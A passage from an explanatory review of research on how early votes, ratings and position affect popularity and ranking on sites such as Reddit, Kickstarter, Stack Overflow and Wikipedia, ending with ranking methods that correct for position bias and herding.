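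The result for comments is less reliable than the result for posts. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size, but the final sample had 35,704 comments with an added upvote, 31,830 with an added downvote and 28,952 with neither. If each comment had an equal chance of each treatment, these groups should differ by a few hundred at most. Either the program didn't assign comments evenly or it lost more of them from some groups than from others, in which case the lost comments may have been unusual.

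Even so, one downvote could plausibly do lasting damage to a comment on Reddit. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments under a post by default, so in a long thread a single early downvote might be enough to push a comment out of view. Users who never see a comment cannot correct an unfair downvote, as users did on the site that ordered comments by time. Exposure does not explain why an added upvote helped comments on that site but did not clearly help them on Reddit, and the two sites differed in many other ways.

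### One early success or four

In 2014 Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil published experiments on four sites. They gave a donation to new projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and a "very helpful" rating to product reviews on Epinions. They also gave awards to some of Wikipedia's most productive editors and 12 signatures to petitions on Change.org. The table shows what percentage then received a donation, a "very helpful" rating, an award or a signature from somebody else. The figures come from *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a news release from University College London.

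| Site | Without the added success | With the added success |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | 52% | 66% |

Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, quotes the paper's averages. Later donations per Kickstarter project rose from 1.11 to 2.49, and later positive ratings per Epinions review rose from 11.4 to 14.9. The researchers chose only Epinions reviews that they considered very helpful, so the added ratings were deserved. The reviews that received no added rating were equally deserving but had fewer ratings two weeks later.

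The researchers then varied the size of the head start. On Kickstarter, they gave projects no donation, one donation of 1% of the funding goal, or four such donations from separate donors. Of the projects with no head start, 32% attracted at least one further donor, compared with 74% of those with one donation and 87% of those with four.

The number of later donations showed the same diminishing return. In his 2019 reanalysis, van de Rijt reports that projects with four early donations received 8.16 times as many later donations as projects with none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The early donations also had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal. Reviews with four added ratings received 1.19 times as many later positive ratings as reviews with none, and 0.91 times as many as reviews with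 one.

Van de Rijt treats these ratios as points on an influence curve. If one project has four donations and another has one, the first has 80% of their combined total. If later donations arrive at a ratio of 1.91 to 1, the leader gets only 66% of them, too few for lock-in. But its lead in donations still grows, because 66% is more than half. A site that ranked projects by total donations would therefore keep the same project on top, even though its share was falling. In this experiment, the two groups of projects were equally good on average, so that ranking would not be a mistake.

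Diminishing returns also limit what a manipulator can achieve. Yong (2014), in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, quotes the researchers' view that manipulation may mainly help people who "cannot muster any initial success otherwise". This may not apply everywhere. Glenski and Weninger describe an earlier experiment in which Hanson and Putler raised software download counters by random amounts, and users were significantly more likely to download the programs with the largest increases.

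### Petitions with large counts and small effects

Displayed support had much less influence on petition signing. In *Social information and political participation on the internet* (2011), Margetts, John and colleagues asked people whether they would sign petitions, and told some of them how many others had signed. They used their own website, so nobody had to find a petition in a ranked list. According to van de Rijt, 62% were willing to sign on average when a petition had fewer than 100 signatures, and 67% when it had more than a million. If people had split their signatures between two equally good petitions in those proportions, the one with more than a million would have received only 52% of new signatures.

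In the 2014 experiment on Change.org, petitions given 12 extra signatures later received an average of 2.32 signatures, compared with 1.74 for those without the extra signatures, a difference that could have been due to chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, repeated the test with 400 petitions of their own. The petitions all called for higher taxes to reduce economic inequality, but differed in the US state, the tax and the argument. Each started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. These totals were too low to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so they could affect readers only through the displayed count.

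Some people signed many of the petitions, and one signed 321 of them. Among people who signed only one, petitions that started with 59 signatures attracted an average of 0.81 more, compared with 0.47 for those that started with five. The difference is about 70%, but only a third of a signature. The researchers estimate that it takes about 150 early signatures to attract one extra signer. They note that feedback could be stronger where early support also brings a petition to more people's attention, or where signers can see that their friends have signed.

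### Separating the author's reaction from added exposure

An upvote can also affect the person who posted the item. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, tested this on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. They followed 22,856 users who had each just posted a question, and gave one anonymous upvote to 3,287 of the questions, two to 3,432 and none to the rest. An upvote shows the asker that somebody valued the question and adds to the asker's reputation score. It also moves the question up in the site's lists and search results.

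Over four weeks, questions with no added votes averaged 75 views, and added upvotes brought about 12 more. The chance of receiving a new answer was 64.7% with added upvotes and 55.8% without. Part of that difference may come from deleted questions. The researchers lost about a third of their original sample, mostly because users deleted their questions, and the losses were somewhat larger in the group with no added votes. Since people delete unanswered questions more often, more of the surviving questions in that group already had an answer at the start. Among questions with no answer at the start, the chance of getting one was 7.9 percentage points higher with added upvotes.

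The added upvotes did not lead to a detectable number of further votes, and Wachs and colleagues conclude that they did not start a chain of upvotes from other users. However, the questions with no added votes gained only 0.07 net votes on average in four weeks. Even a 25% increase, like the one in the 2013 experiment, would have been less than 0.02 votes per question, which this trial could easily have missed. The paper's vote figures are also hard to reconcile. One table shows that treated questions had only 0.22 more votes than the others after four weeks, although the researchers had given each at least one.

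Users whose questions were upvoted became more active. The share who asked another question within four weeks rose from 27.1% to 28.8%, and the share who answered someone else's question rose from 16.3% to 18.4%. A second upvote did not detectably increase either share further, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

To separate the direct signal from the added exposure, the researchers asked what would follow if upvotes affected authors only by bringing them answers. Among authors who had no answer at the start, upvotes raised the chance of receiving one by 7.9 points and the chance of asking another question by 2.7 points. Receiving an answer would then have to make an author

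2.7 / 7.9 = 34 percentage points

more likely to ask again. But among authors whose questions got no added vote, those who received an answer were only about 7 points more likely to ask again than similar authors who didn't. Added exposure can therefore explain only about a fifth of the effect on asking, and most of it must come from the upvote itself. For answering other people's questions, the same calculation gives 29 points against 19, so exposure could explain up to about two thirds of the effect. These limits assume that the comparison among authors without an added vote does not understate the effect of receiving an answer.

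The effect on asking had faded by twelve weeks, but people whose questions were upvoted were still 6.4% more likely to have answered someone. *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 12,182 people who already answered questions. Wachs and colleagues report that an upvote on an answer led to 15% more answering and had no effect on asking.

The models described earlier leave out this feedback because they treat the supply of items as independent of votes. If early votes also affect who keeps posting, luck can influence which items a site has to rank later. The Stack Overflow trial did not measure the quality of people's later posts, so it cannot show whether this effect makes a site better or worse.

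### What an early bump does to the order

If an early upvote raised the final score of any post that received it by 11%, that post would overtake only posts with slightly higher scores. A post that would have finished with 100 points would overtake one with 105 but not one with 120. With the 25% increase from the 2013 experiment, it would overtake both. The number of pairs that would switch order depends on how close the posts' scores are.

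The increase in very high scores on Reddit suggests that the gain is spread much less evenly than this. An average gain of three points could mean, for example, that 99 posts in 100 gain nothing and the other gains about 300. An added vote would then leave most of the order unchanged but sometimes lift a post past many better ones. Still, one random upvote explains little of which posts become hits. If half of all posts got one, only about 55% of the posts that reached 2,000 points would come from that half, compared with 50% if the votes had no effect. Several random upvotes could matter more, although the Kickstarter and Epinions results suggest that each would add less than the one before.

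A bump that lasts until the end of an experiment is not evidence of lock-in. The items with and without added votes were equally good on average, so no difference in quality was pushing the boosted ones back down. Nobody in these experiments put a worse item ahead of a better one and followed the pair, as van de Rijt did with his seven false leads, which took hundreds of choices to disappear. Most Reddit posts drop out of sight before getting that many votes, so a wrong order can last as long as anyone is reading them.

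## Studies of whether high scores mark good content on live sites

Researchers cannot tell whether the highest-scoring items are the best ones just from knowing that an added vote can raise an item's score. They need to estimate the quality of thousands of ordinary items. Stoddard did this for Reddit and Hacker News in 2014, when both sites still showed all visitors roughly the same lists.

### Estimating quality from votes and positions

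Stoddard recorded the votes and position of each article every ten minutes for about two weeks. The records covered the whole Hacker News ranking, which held at most 90 articles at a time, and the top 500 articles in each of five Reddit forums. Stoddard then kept only weekday records from 8am to 8pm, US Eastern time, and dropped articles with too few records.

The model treats the expected number of votes in ten minutes as a product of four factors:

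Q × P × A × S^β

Q is the article's own appeal, P depends on its position, A depends on its age, and S is its current score. The exponent β measures how strongly a high score attracts further votes. If β were 0.3, doubling the score would bring in 23% more votes. Each position has its own P, so higher positions do not automatically get more attention in the model.

A regression can separate these factors because the same article appears in several positions as it ages. If articles typically get twice as many votes in fifth place as they did in tenth, after allowing for age and score, then the estimated P for fifth place is twice that for tenth.

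In a regression of this kind, the predicted votes for each article add up to the votes it actually received. Its estimated appeal is therefore

Q = votes received / votes expected for an article with Q = 1

where the expected votes are for the same positions, ages and scores. If one article got 120 votes where 100 were expected, its Q is 1.2. If another got 60 where 40 were expected, its Q is 1.5, so the model rates it higher although it got half as many votes. On Reddit, where people can also vote down, Stoddard multiplied Q by the share of upvotes minus the share of downvotes. The result estimates independent-vote quality, up to a constant that is the same for every article in a list.

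Nobody knows how a Reddit post would score if people voted independently, so Stoddard tested the method on Music Lab, where one group, the "independent world", had chosen songs without seeing download counts. The model used only data from the eight worlds that ranked songs by downloads. Its predictions explained 80% of the variance in downloads in the independent world, and were about 10% too low for every song.

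This is good evidence that the method can work, but Music Lab was an easier case than a live site. Each song had eight separate histories and often held different positions in them, whereas an article on Hacker News has one history. The songs also didn't go out of date during the experiment.

### How closely scores followed estimated quality

Stoddard compared each article's estimated quality with its final score and with its estimated views. An article's estimated views are the sum of the position factors for all the places it occupied. The table gives the rank correlations.

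| List | Articles | Median score | Quality and score | Quality and views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 750 | 39 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| r/todayilearned | 1,187 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 2,249 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| r/pics | 1,883 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| r/news | 1,132 | 6 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 1,417 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

If quality and score both followed bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.80 would mean that the better of two random articles had the higher score about 80% of the time. A correlation of 0.54 would mean about 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The two highest correlations come from the two lists where a typical article had the most votes, as expected, since chance matters less with more votes.

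Stoddard found only a few mediocre articles among the most popular in a forum, and only a few very good ones with low scores. The same method gave a correlation of 0.57 for Music Lab. Stoddard concludes that scores tracked quality significantly better on the live sites than in Music Lab, although the correlation for r/worldnews was slightly lower than Music Lab's and the one for r/news was barely higher.

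Hacker News had the strongest link between quality and score but the weakest between quality and views. Stoddard had expected weak articles to stay on its front page longer than on Reddit, because readers cannot vote them down. Weak articles did get a relatively large share of views, but those views did not bring enough votes to disrupt the order of the final scores. An article's score was therefore a better guide to its quality than how long it had spent near the top.

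### What votes cannot reveal without random positions

The correlations between quality and score may be too high, because the same votes enter both numbers. An article that happens to get 10% more votes than it deserves has a higher score and also a higher estimated quality. This matters most for articles with few votes. If an article can expect five votes, chance alone will typically move the total by 45%, or roughly two votes.

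Another problem could make the correlations too low. The regression relies on articles changing position, but these changes aren't random. A story may climb because new events made it more interesting, in which case it would have gained votes in any position. The regression would attribute some of those votes to position and underestimate the quality of stories that reach the top.

The two errors work in opposite directions, and the data do not show which is larger. If the site had assigned positions at random, even for a few minutes at a time, the average difference in votes between positions would have measured the effect of position directly. The experiment with a hundred science stories could measure the effect this way because some people saw the stories in random order.

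The mix of readers can also differ between positions, as in the earlier example of casual readers and enthusiasts. Adjusting for the number of views cannot correct for this difference.

A change in a site's rules can sometimes serve as a substitute for a randomized experiment, as when Stack Overflow began to shuffle answers with equal scores. In 2013 Reddit let moderators hide comment scores for a fixed period. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani) compares 68 matched software development and data science communities, some with visible scores and some with hidden scores. But moderators chose whether to hide scores, so the communities may have differed in other ways that the matching missed.

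### Good submissions that nobody noticed

Stoddard's results apply only to articles that got a reasonable amount of attention. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 appeared in the main ranking, and the analysis used 750. On r/pics, only a quarter of pictures reached the top 100. Stoddard therefore suggests that many submissions first disappear almost at once, regardless of quality, and that votes then sort the rest fairly well.

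Many posts drop out at the first stage. In *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (2015), Olson examined every Reddit post from August 2014 and found that about 52% finished with a score of 1 or less. A new post starts at 1, so these posts gained no net upvotes. Olson counts all of them as ignored, but some scored below 1 because people had seen them and voted them down.

Low scores alone cannot show whether the lost posts were good. Reposts provide a better test because the same picture gets another chance. Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech studied them after students complained that links they had posted without success later became popular when somebody else posted them. According to Nieman Lab, Gilbert's 2013 study found that 52% of the links that reached Reddit's front page had already been posted by a different user. (The match with Olson's 52% is a coincidence.) Olson points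 out that the study covered only r/pics.

So Reddit often missed a picture that it later made popular. However, the figure describes only pictures that eventually succeeded, and it fits very different accounts of how many never did. Suppose every submission of a good picture has the same chance s of becoming popular, and after each failure somebody posts it again with probability r. Among the pictures that become popular, the share that failed at least once is

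(1 − s) × r

If this equals 52%, there are many possible combinations of s and r.

| Chance of a repost after a failure (r) | Chance that one submission succeeds (s) | Good pictures that ever become popular |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 100% |
| 80% | 35% | 73% |
| 60% | 13% | 28% |

In the first row, Reddit users find every good picture, though sometimes late. In the last row, they miss almost three quarters of them. Which row is most accurate depends on how often people repost good pictures that have failed, which is hard to measure when nobody has identified those pictures as good.

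Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, told Nieman Lab that the site exists for its readers rather than its submitters, so it is "not necessarily bad" if something succeeds only on the third attempt. His argument is reasonable for readers who want entertaining pictures, but weaker for news, which may be out of date by the third attempt, and for photographers whose pictures become popular under somebody else's name. Martin also said that truly remarkable posts have no trouble getting noticed, but repost data cannot confirm this because they leave out posts that failed and were never resubmitted.

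### The same picture with a different title

Gilbert considered whether the later submissions succeeded because they were better. Most reposts had a new title, but most of the new titles kept more than half of the original words. He concluded that if titles explain the result, their effect is probably subtle.

Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *What's in a name?*, used much more data to study titles. They collected 132,307 submissions of 16,736 pictures to 867 Reddit communities, an average of about eight submissions per picture. One picture, of Abraham Lincoln and a bear, appeared 25 times. Four of its submissions were titled "'Merica!" or something very similar, and only the second did well.

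The researchers predicted how each submission would score compared with others in the same community at the same time of day. They tested several models on randomly held-out submissions. A model based only on which picture was submitted and how many times it had been posted before explained 5% of the variance in scores. Adding the communities involved, the time since earlier submissions and the success of those submissions raised this to 53%. Adding the title raised it to 62%.

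Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that good content "speaks for itself" and that the title matters less. This needs qualifying given the 5% figure, because knowing which picture was submitted was of little use without knowing where and when people had already seen it. Much of the variation between submissions was not luck, though. A picture that has just succeeded in a large community usually does badly soon afterwards because people remember it. The remaining 38% includes early luck and everything else the model missed.

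They also tested titles on the live site by posting each of 85 pictures twice, at about the same time but in different communities, once with a title their model rated highly and once with a title it rated poorly. The posts with highly rated titles collected 10,959 points in total, and those with poorly rated titles collected 3,438. Two of the posts with highly rated titles reached Reddit's front page. Posts that popular can contribute a large part of such a total, so the threefold difference is weak evidence about a typical post.

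Whether a better title counts as better quality depends on what the votes are supposed to measure. Independent-vote quality covers the whole submission, including the title, because voters with no other information would still read the title. By that standard, some of Gilbert's overlooked pictures may have deserved their first low score, though someone who cares only about the picture would still call that score a mistake.

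### Ratings that decide who rates next

On sites that display average ratings, an item's current average can affect who rates it next. In *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2018), Le Mens and co-authors analyzed more than 80 million online ratings and found that items with high averages tended to attract more new ratings than items with low ones. Their simulations showed that this tendency makes averages too low overall.

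As with the product reviews described earlier, films with undeserved high ratings attract new raters who correct them, but undeserved low ratings keep new raters away and so go uncorrected. Suppose many films are equally good, and half of viewers would give any of them four stars while the other half would give two, so each film's true average is three. By chance, about half the films get four stars as their first rating. These attract more viewers, and their averages fall to about three. The rest start with two stars, attract nobody else, and stay at two. The mean of the displayed averages is therefore about 2.5.

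This can also put films in the wrong order. If 70% of viewers would give a better film four stars and the rest would give it two, its true average is 3.4. But its first rating has a 30% chance of being two stars, and the film then stays below every film in the first group that had a lucky start. Le Mens and co-authors found that items with few ratings are affected most and tend to rank lower than their quality deserves. They found the predicted pattern in an experiment and in large sets of real ratings.

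Every rating in this example is honest, and nobody follows the crowd when choosing how many stars to give. So hiding the average while people rate would not help, because the average has already influenced their decision to watch the film.

*The Fateful First Consumer Review* (Park, Shin and Xie, 2021) compares vacuum cleaners sold on both Amazon and Best Buy, which each collect their own reviews. For more than 30% of the models sold on both sites, the first review was positive on one and negative on the other, according to a summary, *The First-Review Effect*. After 36 months, these models still had lower ratings and fewer reviews on the site where the first review was negative.

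The University of South Carolina, where Park works, reports a difference in average rating of 0.29 stars one year after the first review. When there are few reviews, a gap of that size could arise without the first review influencing anyone. If a product has 14 reviews, changing the first from five stars to one lowers the average by 4/14, or 0.29. The difference in the number of reviews is stronger evidence of influence, because it grew over time. Park and colleagues attribute this growth to sales lost after a bad first review.

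The comparison keeps the product the same, but the customers and the service can still differ between shops. If one shop delivered more machines late or damaged, for example, both its first review and its later ones could be lower.

### Late votes in Wikipedia's elections

A vote count does not normally show why people voted as they did. Wikipedia's elections for administrators, volunteers with extra powers on the site, are an exception because editors vote publicly and usually give a short reason. Voting lasts about a week, and then an official called a bureaucrat decides whether there is enough support. Candidates are not ranked, so earlier votes do not affect how easily later voters find them, but later voters can see all the earlier votes and reasons.

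Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, analysed 198,275 votes from 4,003 of these elections between 2003 and 2013. They used word lists to score each reason. A reason scored higher if it was emphatic, confident and specific or pointed to evidence, and lower if it deferred to others, as in "Support, per above". They then adjusted for text length and vote direction to measure how far a firm vote came with a thin reason.

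Later voters gave slightly weaker reasons for their votes. Between the first voter and the last, deferential language rose by 0.12 standard deviations and references to evidence fell by 0.08. Differences between early and late voters don't explain these shifts, since the overall pattern was somewhat stronger when the researchers accounted for each voter's usual style and for differences between elections.

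Late voters' reasons thinned more in close elections than in landslides. If voters had been following the count, the effect should have been largest when the result looked most certain. Arriving late made almost no difference once Chen and colleagues accounted for how much earlier voters had written. Reasons became thinner after others had cited a lot of evidence, but not after others had merely deferred. The researchers conclude that late voters had little left to add.

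This counts against simple herding on the score, but it does not fully separate herding from agreement. A late voter who writes "per above" may have read and checked the evidence, or may have checked nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which from the text. No one has yet checked the word-list scores by hand, either.

For the same reason, the study gives no figure for how much the margins overstate independent scrutiny, though it is plausible that they do. If 40 of 80 supporters wrote only "per above", the total could represent anywhere from 40 to 80 separate judgements.

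Chen and colleagues also measured quality independently of the votes, using the later records of 1,902 elected administrators. Administrators whose elections showed more deference were no less active afterwards and no more likely to lose their powers for misconduct or other cause. This suggests that copying did not lead Wikipedia to choose worse administrators, although staying active and keeping the role do not show that an administrator made good decisions. The vote margin can therefore be a poor guide to how carefully voters examined a candidate, even if the right candidate won.

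### AI agents that vote and AI search that reads the votes

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, copies Reddit's design but admits only AI agents as members. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed its first 40 days and found that 54% of posts and 97% of comments had no upvotes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, cite a study in which the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of all upvotes. A post's upvotes had a correlation of only 0.06 with its length but 0.32 with its number of comments, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to visibility. Length is a crude measure of quality, so the low correlation does not prove that the agents ignored merit. The site's instructions listed commenting, but not voting, as a routine step, which may explain why so few agents voted. The link between comments and upvotes remained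 weak after the launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, studied 4.2 million posts over eight months and found that a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two rise roughly in proportion.

Votes can also affect what people read in AI answers, where no ranking is visible. Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, retrieves posts and comments and combines them into a single reply. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) turned 10,000 Reddit posts into short questions and put each to the tool three times. It retrieved the original post for 36% of questions from large communities and 43% from small ones. A tenfold higher score was associated with about 64% higher odds of retrieval in large communities and 42% in small ones. Within discussions, the tool favoured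 comments that were already prominent. High-scoring posts may also be clearer or more useful, so the study does not show that the score itself caused the difference. But if early luck raised a post's score, that luck can also make the post more likely to be used in an AI answer.

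## Tests of ranking rules that correct for their own influence

The simplest way for a ranking to correct for its own influence is to divide each item's votes by the number of people who saw it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people who saw one item upvoted it, as did 30 of the 200 who saw another. The first item has more votes, but the second ranks higher after the correction because its rate is 15% rather than 10%. The site needs to know how many people saw each item, and each item needs enough viewers to give a reliable rate.

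### Rates from small samples

If the viewers are random samples, luck typically moves the first item's rate by about one percentage point and the second's by about 2.5, so the second item is probably better. A third item with three votes from 20 viewers would also have a rate of 15%, but luck typically moves that rate by eight points.

Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends ranking items by a lower confidence bound, which is roughly the lowest true rate that fits the votes reasonably well. If a share p of n people voted for an item, the bound is

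(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval.

| Votes | Viewers | Rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 200 | 15% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 15% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 20.7% |

The bound keeps the second item ahead of the first but puts the third behind both. The last row shows that the formula can set the bound too high when votes are rare and the sample is tiny. An item with a true rate of 10% has a 10% chance of getting a vote from its first viewer, and that vote would put it at the top of this list. The mistake would be brief, because two more viewers who didn't vote would lower the item's bound to about 6%.

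Miller's main version uses the share of positive ratings, which needs no data on exposure. Two upvotes and no downvotes give a bound of 34%, while 100 upvotes and one downvote give 95%. According to Miller, Reddit, Yelp and Digg have used the method. But people who find something mediocre often don't rate it, so Miller suggests that positive ratings per view may be more useful for a list of top-rated items.

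A confidence bound corrects only for chance. If a false lead has swayed the voters, more votes will move the bound closer to the wrong rate. New items also start at the bottom, because an item without votes has a bound of zero. A commenter in *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, a forum discussion of the problem, points out that showing an item is also useful for learning about it, and that this becomes less useful as more people read the item without upvoting it.

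### Estimating how many people looked

A site can record how often it displayed an item, but not how often anyone looked at it. The same commenter suggests guessing from the user's screen size and how far they scrolled. Search engine researchers usually estimate the probability that a user looks at each position, then add up these probabilities over every time the item was displayed, as *Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does. If an item is shown to 600 visitors in first place, where everybody looks, and to 1,000 visitors in a position that 40% of them reach, its estimated exposure is 600 + 400 = 1,000.

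Inverse-propensity weighting makes the same kind of correction one vote at a time. It divides each vote by the propensity, which is the probability that a user looks at that position. In the opening example, 40% of readers reached the late answer, so each of its votes counts as 2.5. Its 12 votes become 30, while the early answer's 20 votes remain 20.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, prove that this weighting gives the right answer on average. Someone who would upvote an item sees it with probability p, and their vote then counts as 1/p, so their expected contribution is p × 1/p = 1. The proof requires p to be above zero, because no weight can recover votes for an item that nobody could see.

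The weights also magnify random variation in the votes. The late answer's 12 votes would typically vary by about three from one group of 100 readers to the next, so its weighted total varies by about eight, twice as much as the early answer's. In a position that only 1% of readers reach, each vote counts as 100, so a single careless click could put an item on top.

Joachims and colleagues estimated the propensities by swapping randomly chosen results into first place in a small pilot. Users in such a pilot get slightly worse lists, but a site that has already tried several ranking rules can skip the pilot and instead compare how often people clicked on the same item in different positions.

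Joachims and colleagues found that the weighting improved rankings both in simulations and on a working search engine. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) later ran a test with much more data, reported in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. They trained ranking models on past clicks from Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and compared the models' rankings with experts' judgements of relevance, a form of external quality. Position bias on Baidu was strong, and correcting for it made the models better at predicting clicks, but it did not consistently bring their rankings closer to the experts' judgements.

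Several things could explain this. Users and experts may want different things. Users may also click on top results because they trust the search engine, and correcting for exposure alone does not remove that bias. Baidu's models also had to learn general rules for scoring documents, mostly for searches that were not in the training data, which is harder than correcting the votes on one page of answers. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) reports a similar gap between one popular method's results on artificial and real clicks, and questions the assumption that a click depends only on position and relevance.

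### Inferring the better of two answers

When everybody sees both answers, the site doesn't need to estimate exposure, but it still has to correct for people who favour the top one. Burghardt and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case called RAICR (Rectifying Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking). It uses the model they fitted to their two-answer experiment, in which some people choose at random, some take the top answer regardless of quality, and the rest choose on merit.

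In the RAICR simulations, 9% of people chose at random and 20% of the others took the top answer regardless of its quality. If two answers were equally good, the one on top would therefore get 59% of the votes and the one below 41%. RAICR in effect compares each answer's share of the votes with the share that an equally good rival would get in the same position.

Suppose that the answer on top leads by 555 votes to 445, and that it has been on top throughout. The lower answer has 44.5% of the votes, which is more than 41%, so it is probably better. If s is the share of unbiased voters who prefer it, the model gives

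0.045 + 0.728s = 0.445

and s is about 55%. RAICR would move the lower answer to the top, whereas a ranking by total votes would leave it below and its deficit would tend to grow. If the order has changed during the voting, RAICR looks for the value of s that best explains the votes cast under both orders. The site only has to record how many votes each answer received in each position.

The inference requires more votes when the answers are close. By the same formula, identifying the better answer with 95% reliability takes about 500 votes if 55% of unbiased voters prefer it, but about 30 if 70% do.

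In the simulations, after 20 to 50 votes, RAICR put the better answer first at least as often as popularity ranking did. Its advantage was larger after 500 votes, and after 20,000 it was almost always right. It also did better than recency ranking, which puts the most recently chosen answer first. Recency ranking avoids lock-in, but it doesn't accumulate evidence, so more votes don't make it more accurate. In the model, it puts the better answer first only 54% of the time if 55% of unbiased voters prefer that answer, and 77% of the time if 80% do.

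RAICR's main weakness is its dependence on the model. If a site underestimates position bias, some lock-in remains. When the true bias is 0.3 and the site assumes 0.2 and no random voting, a better answer at the bottom needs the support of about 56% of unbiased voters to rise. Under popularity ranking, it would need 71%, so even a poor correction helps. Overestimating the bias can make RAICR slightly worse than popularity ranking, as it did after 20,000 votes when the true bias was 0.1 and the answers started level.

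A site would have to measure the bias on its own pages, since just adding a popularity label quadrupled the bias in the experiment. Burghardt and colleagues tested the algorithm only with two answers and simulated voters who behaved as the model assumes.

### Adjusting votes for what voters could see

Pages with many answers and visible scores need a correction for herding as well as position. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, estimate how people would have voted on an answer if it had appeared in other positions and with other earlier votes. Their model gives the log-odds that a vote is positive as

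q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D)

Here q is the answer's quality, R summarises how positive its earlier votes were, L is its relative length, and D is its position, with 1 at the top. The coefficient λ measures the influence of earlier votes, and β measures the influence of position. If β were 1, moving an answer from first to second place would lower the odds of an upvote by about 15%.

The method fits the model to a site's voting history, then averages the predicted votes over many combinations of position and earlier votes. Votes that were easy to get therefore count for less. In one of the paper's small examples, two answers each receive three upvotes, but one is always in first place and the other always in second. The estimated quality is 0.466 for the answer in first place and 0.486 for the answer in second.

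Votes against the majority also count for more. In another example, one answer gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while the votes on a second answer alternate between up and down. Both have a net score of zero, but the first gets the lower estimate (−0.146 compared with −0.118) because its downvotes went against a clear positive majority.

Liu and colleagues fitted the model to the 120 largest communities on Stack Exchange. Mathematical communities showed high conformity and little position bias, while politics and philosophy showed the opposite. Some computing communities, such as Ask Ubuntu, were also especially sensitive to position. However, the measure of conformity is the typical odds that a vote agrees with the majority, which also depend on the answer's quality. Mathematicians who independently recognise a correct proof would raise this measure just as people who copy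 one another would.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial votes, for which they knew each answer's quality. In a simulation of the politics community, it ordered about 74% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 69% for net votes. The test favoured the method because the method's own model had generated the votes.

They also tested it on real past votes, using GPT-4o, a language model, to rate how positive the comments on each answer were and how helpful the answer was. By either measure, the adjusted ranking beat both net votes and an earlier model that didn't correct for position in 74% to 78% of the communities. The agreement was still modest. In the politics community, the adjusted ranking agreed with GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings on about 63% of pairs, against 54% for net votes.

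GPT-4o's ratings are an imperfect external measure of quality. GPT-4o read the comments before rating helpfulness, so the two measures overlap, and commenters could see the scores. The study also didn't compare the method with simply ranking by the share of positive votes, which might have achieved some of the same gain.

The method needs a complete history of votes and positions, and it assumes that length is the only other feature that affects both an answer's position and its later votes. The author's reputation plausibly affects both too, since gold badges attract votes on the same network. The data also leave out people who read an answer without voting, so the method can adjust the votes cast but cannot estimate how many more an answer would have received if more people had seen it. Nobody has yet tested whether readers find better answers when shown the adjusted rankings.

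### Giving unseen items a random place

None of these formulas can estimate the quality of an item that nobody has seen. Pandey and colleagues proposed a rule for search engines that reserves some places for such items. The most popular page stays in first place. For each place below that, the engine picks a random unseen page with probability 10% and otherwise takes the next most popular page. Once somebody has seen a page, the engine ranks it by popularity.

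The drawback is that some users get an untested page instead of a proven one. Pandey and colleagues assume that a position's visits are proportional to its rank to the power −3/2, which gives first place about 39% of visits in a list of 10,000 pages. Protecting first place therefore limits the experiment to about 6% of visits, as long as there are enough unseen pages, compared with 10% if the experiment started at first place.

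In the simulations, this small amount of randomness gave most of the possible benefit. It helped more when pages lasted longer, because fewer new pages then competed for the reserved places. Each new page got larger and more frequent boosts, so users found the good ones quickly. When an average page received 1,000 visits a day, randomness was unnecessary because users found the good pages anyway. The simulated users judged pages on merit once they had seen them, so the results do not cover herding.

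The researchers' live test on a joke site, described earlier, was more cautious than this rule because it left the top 20 places alone. The share of "funny" votes rose by about 60%. That figure includes votes on new jokes that turned out to be bad, so it reflects part of the harm from showing new jokes as well as the benefit.

### Hiding scores and ranking by estimated quality

Burghardt and colleagues suggest that sites hide an item's popularity until it has enough votes, though they did not test this. In the models described earlier, hiding popularity makes early votes more informative. But readers lose whatever help the scores would have given them, and the order of the list can still reveal which items are ahead.

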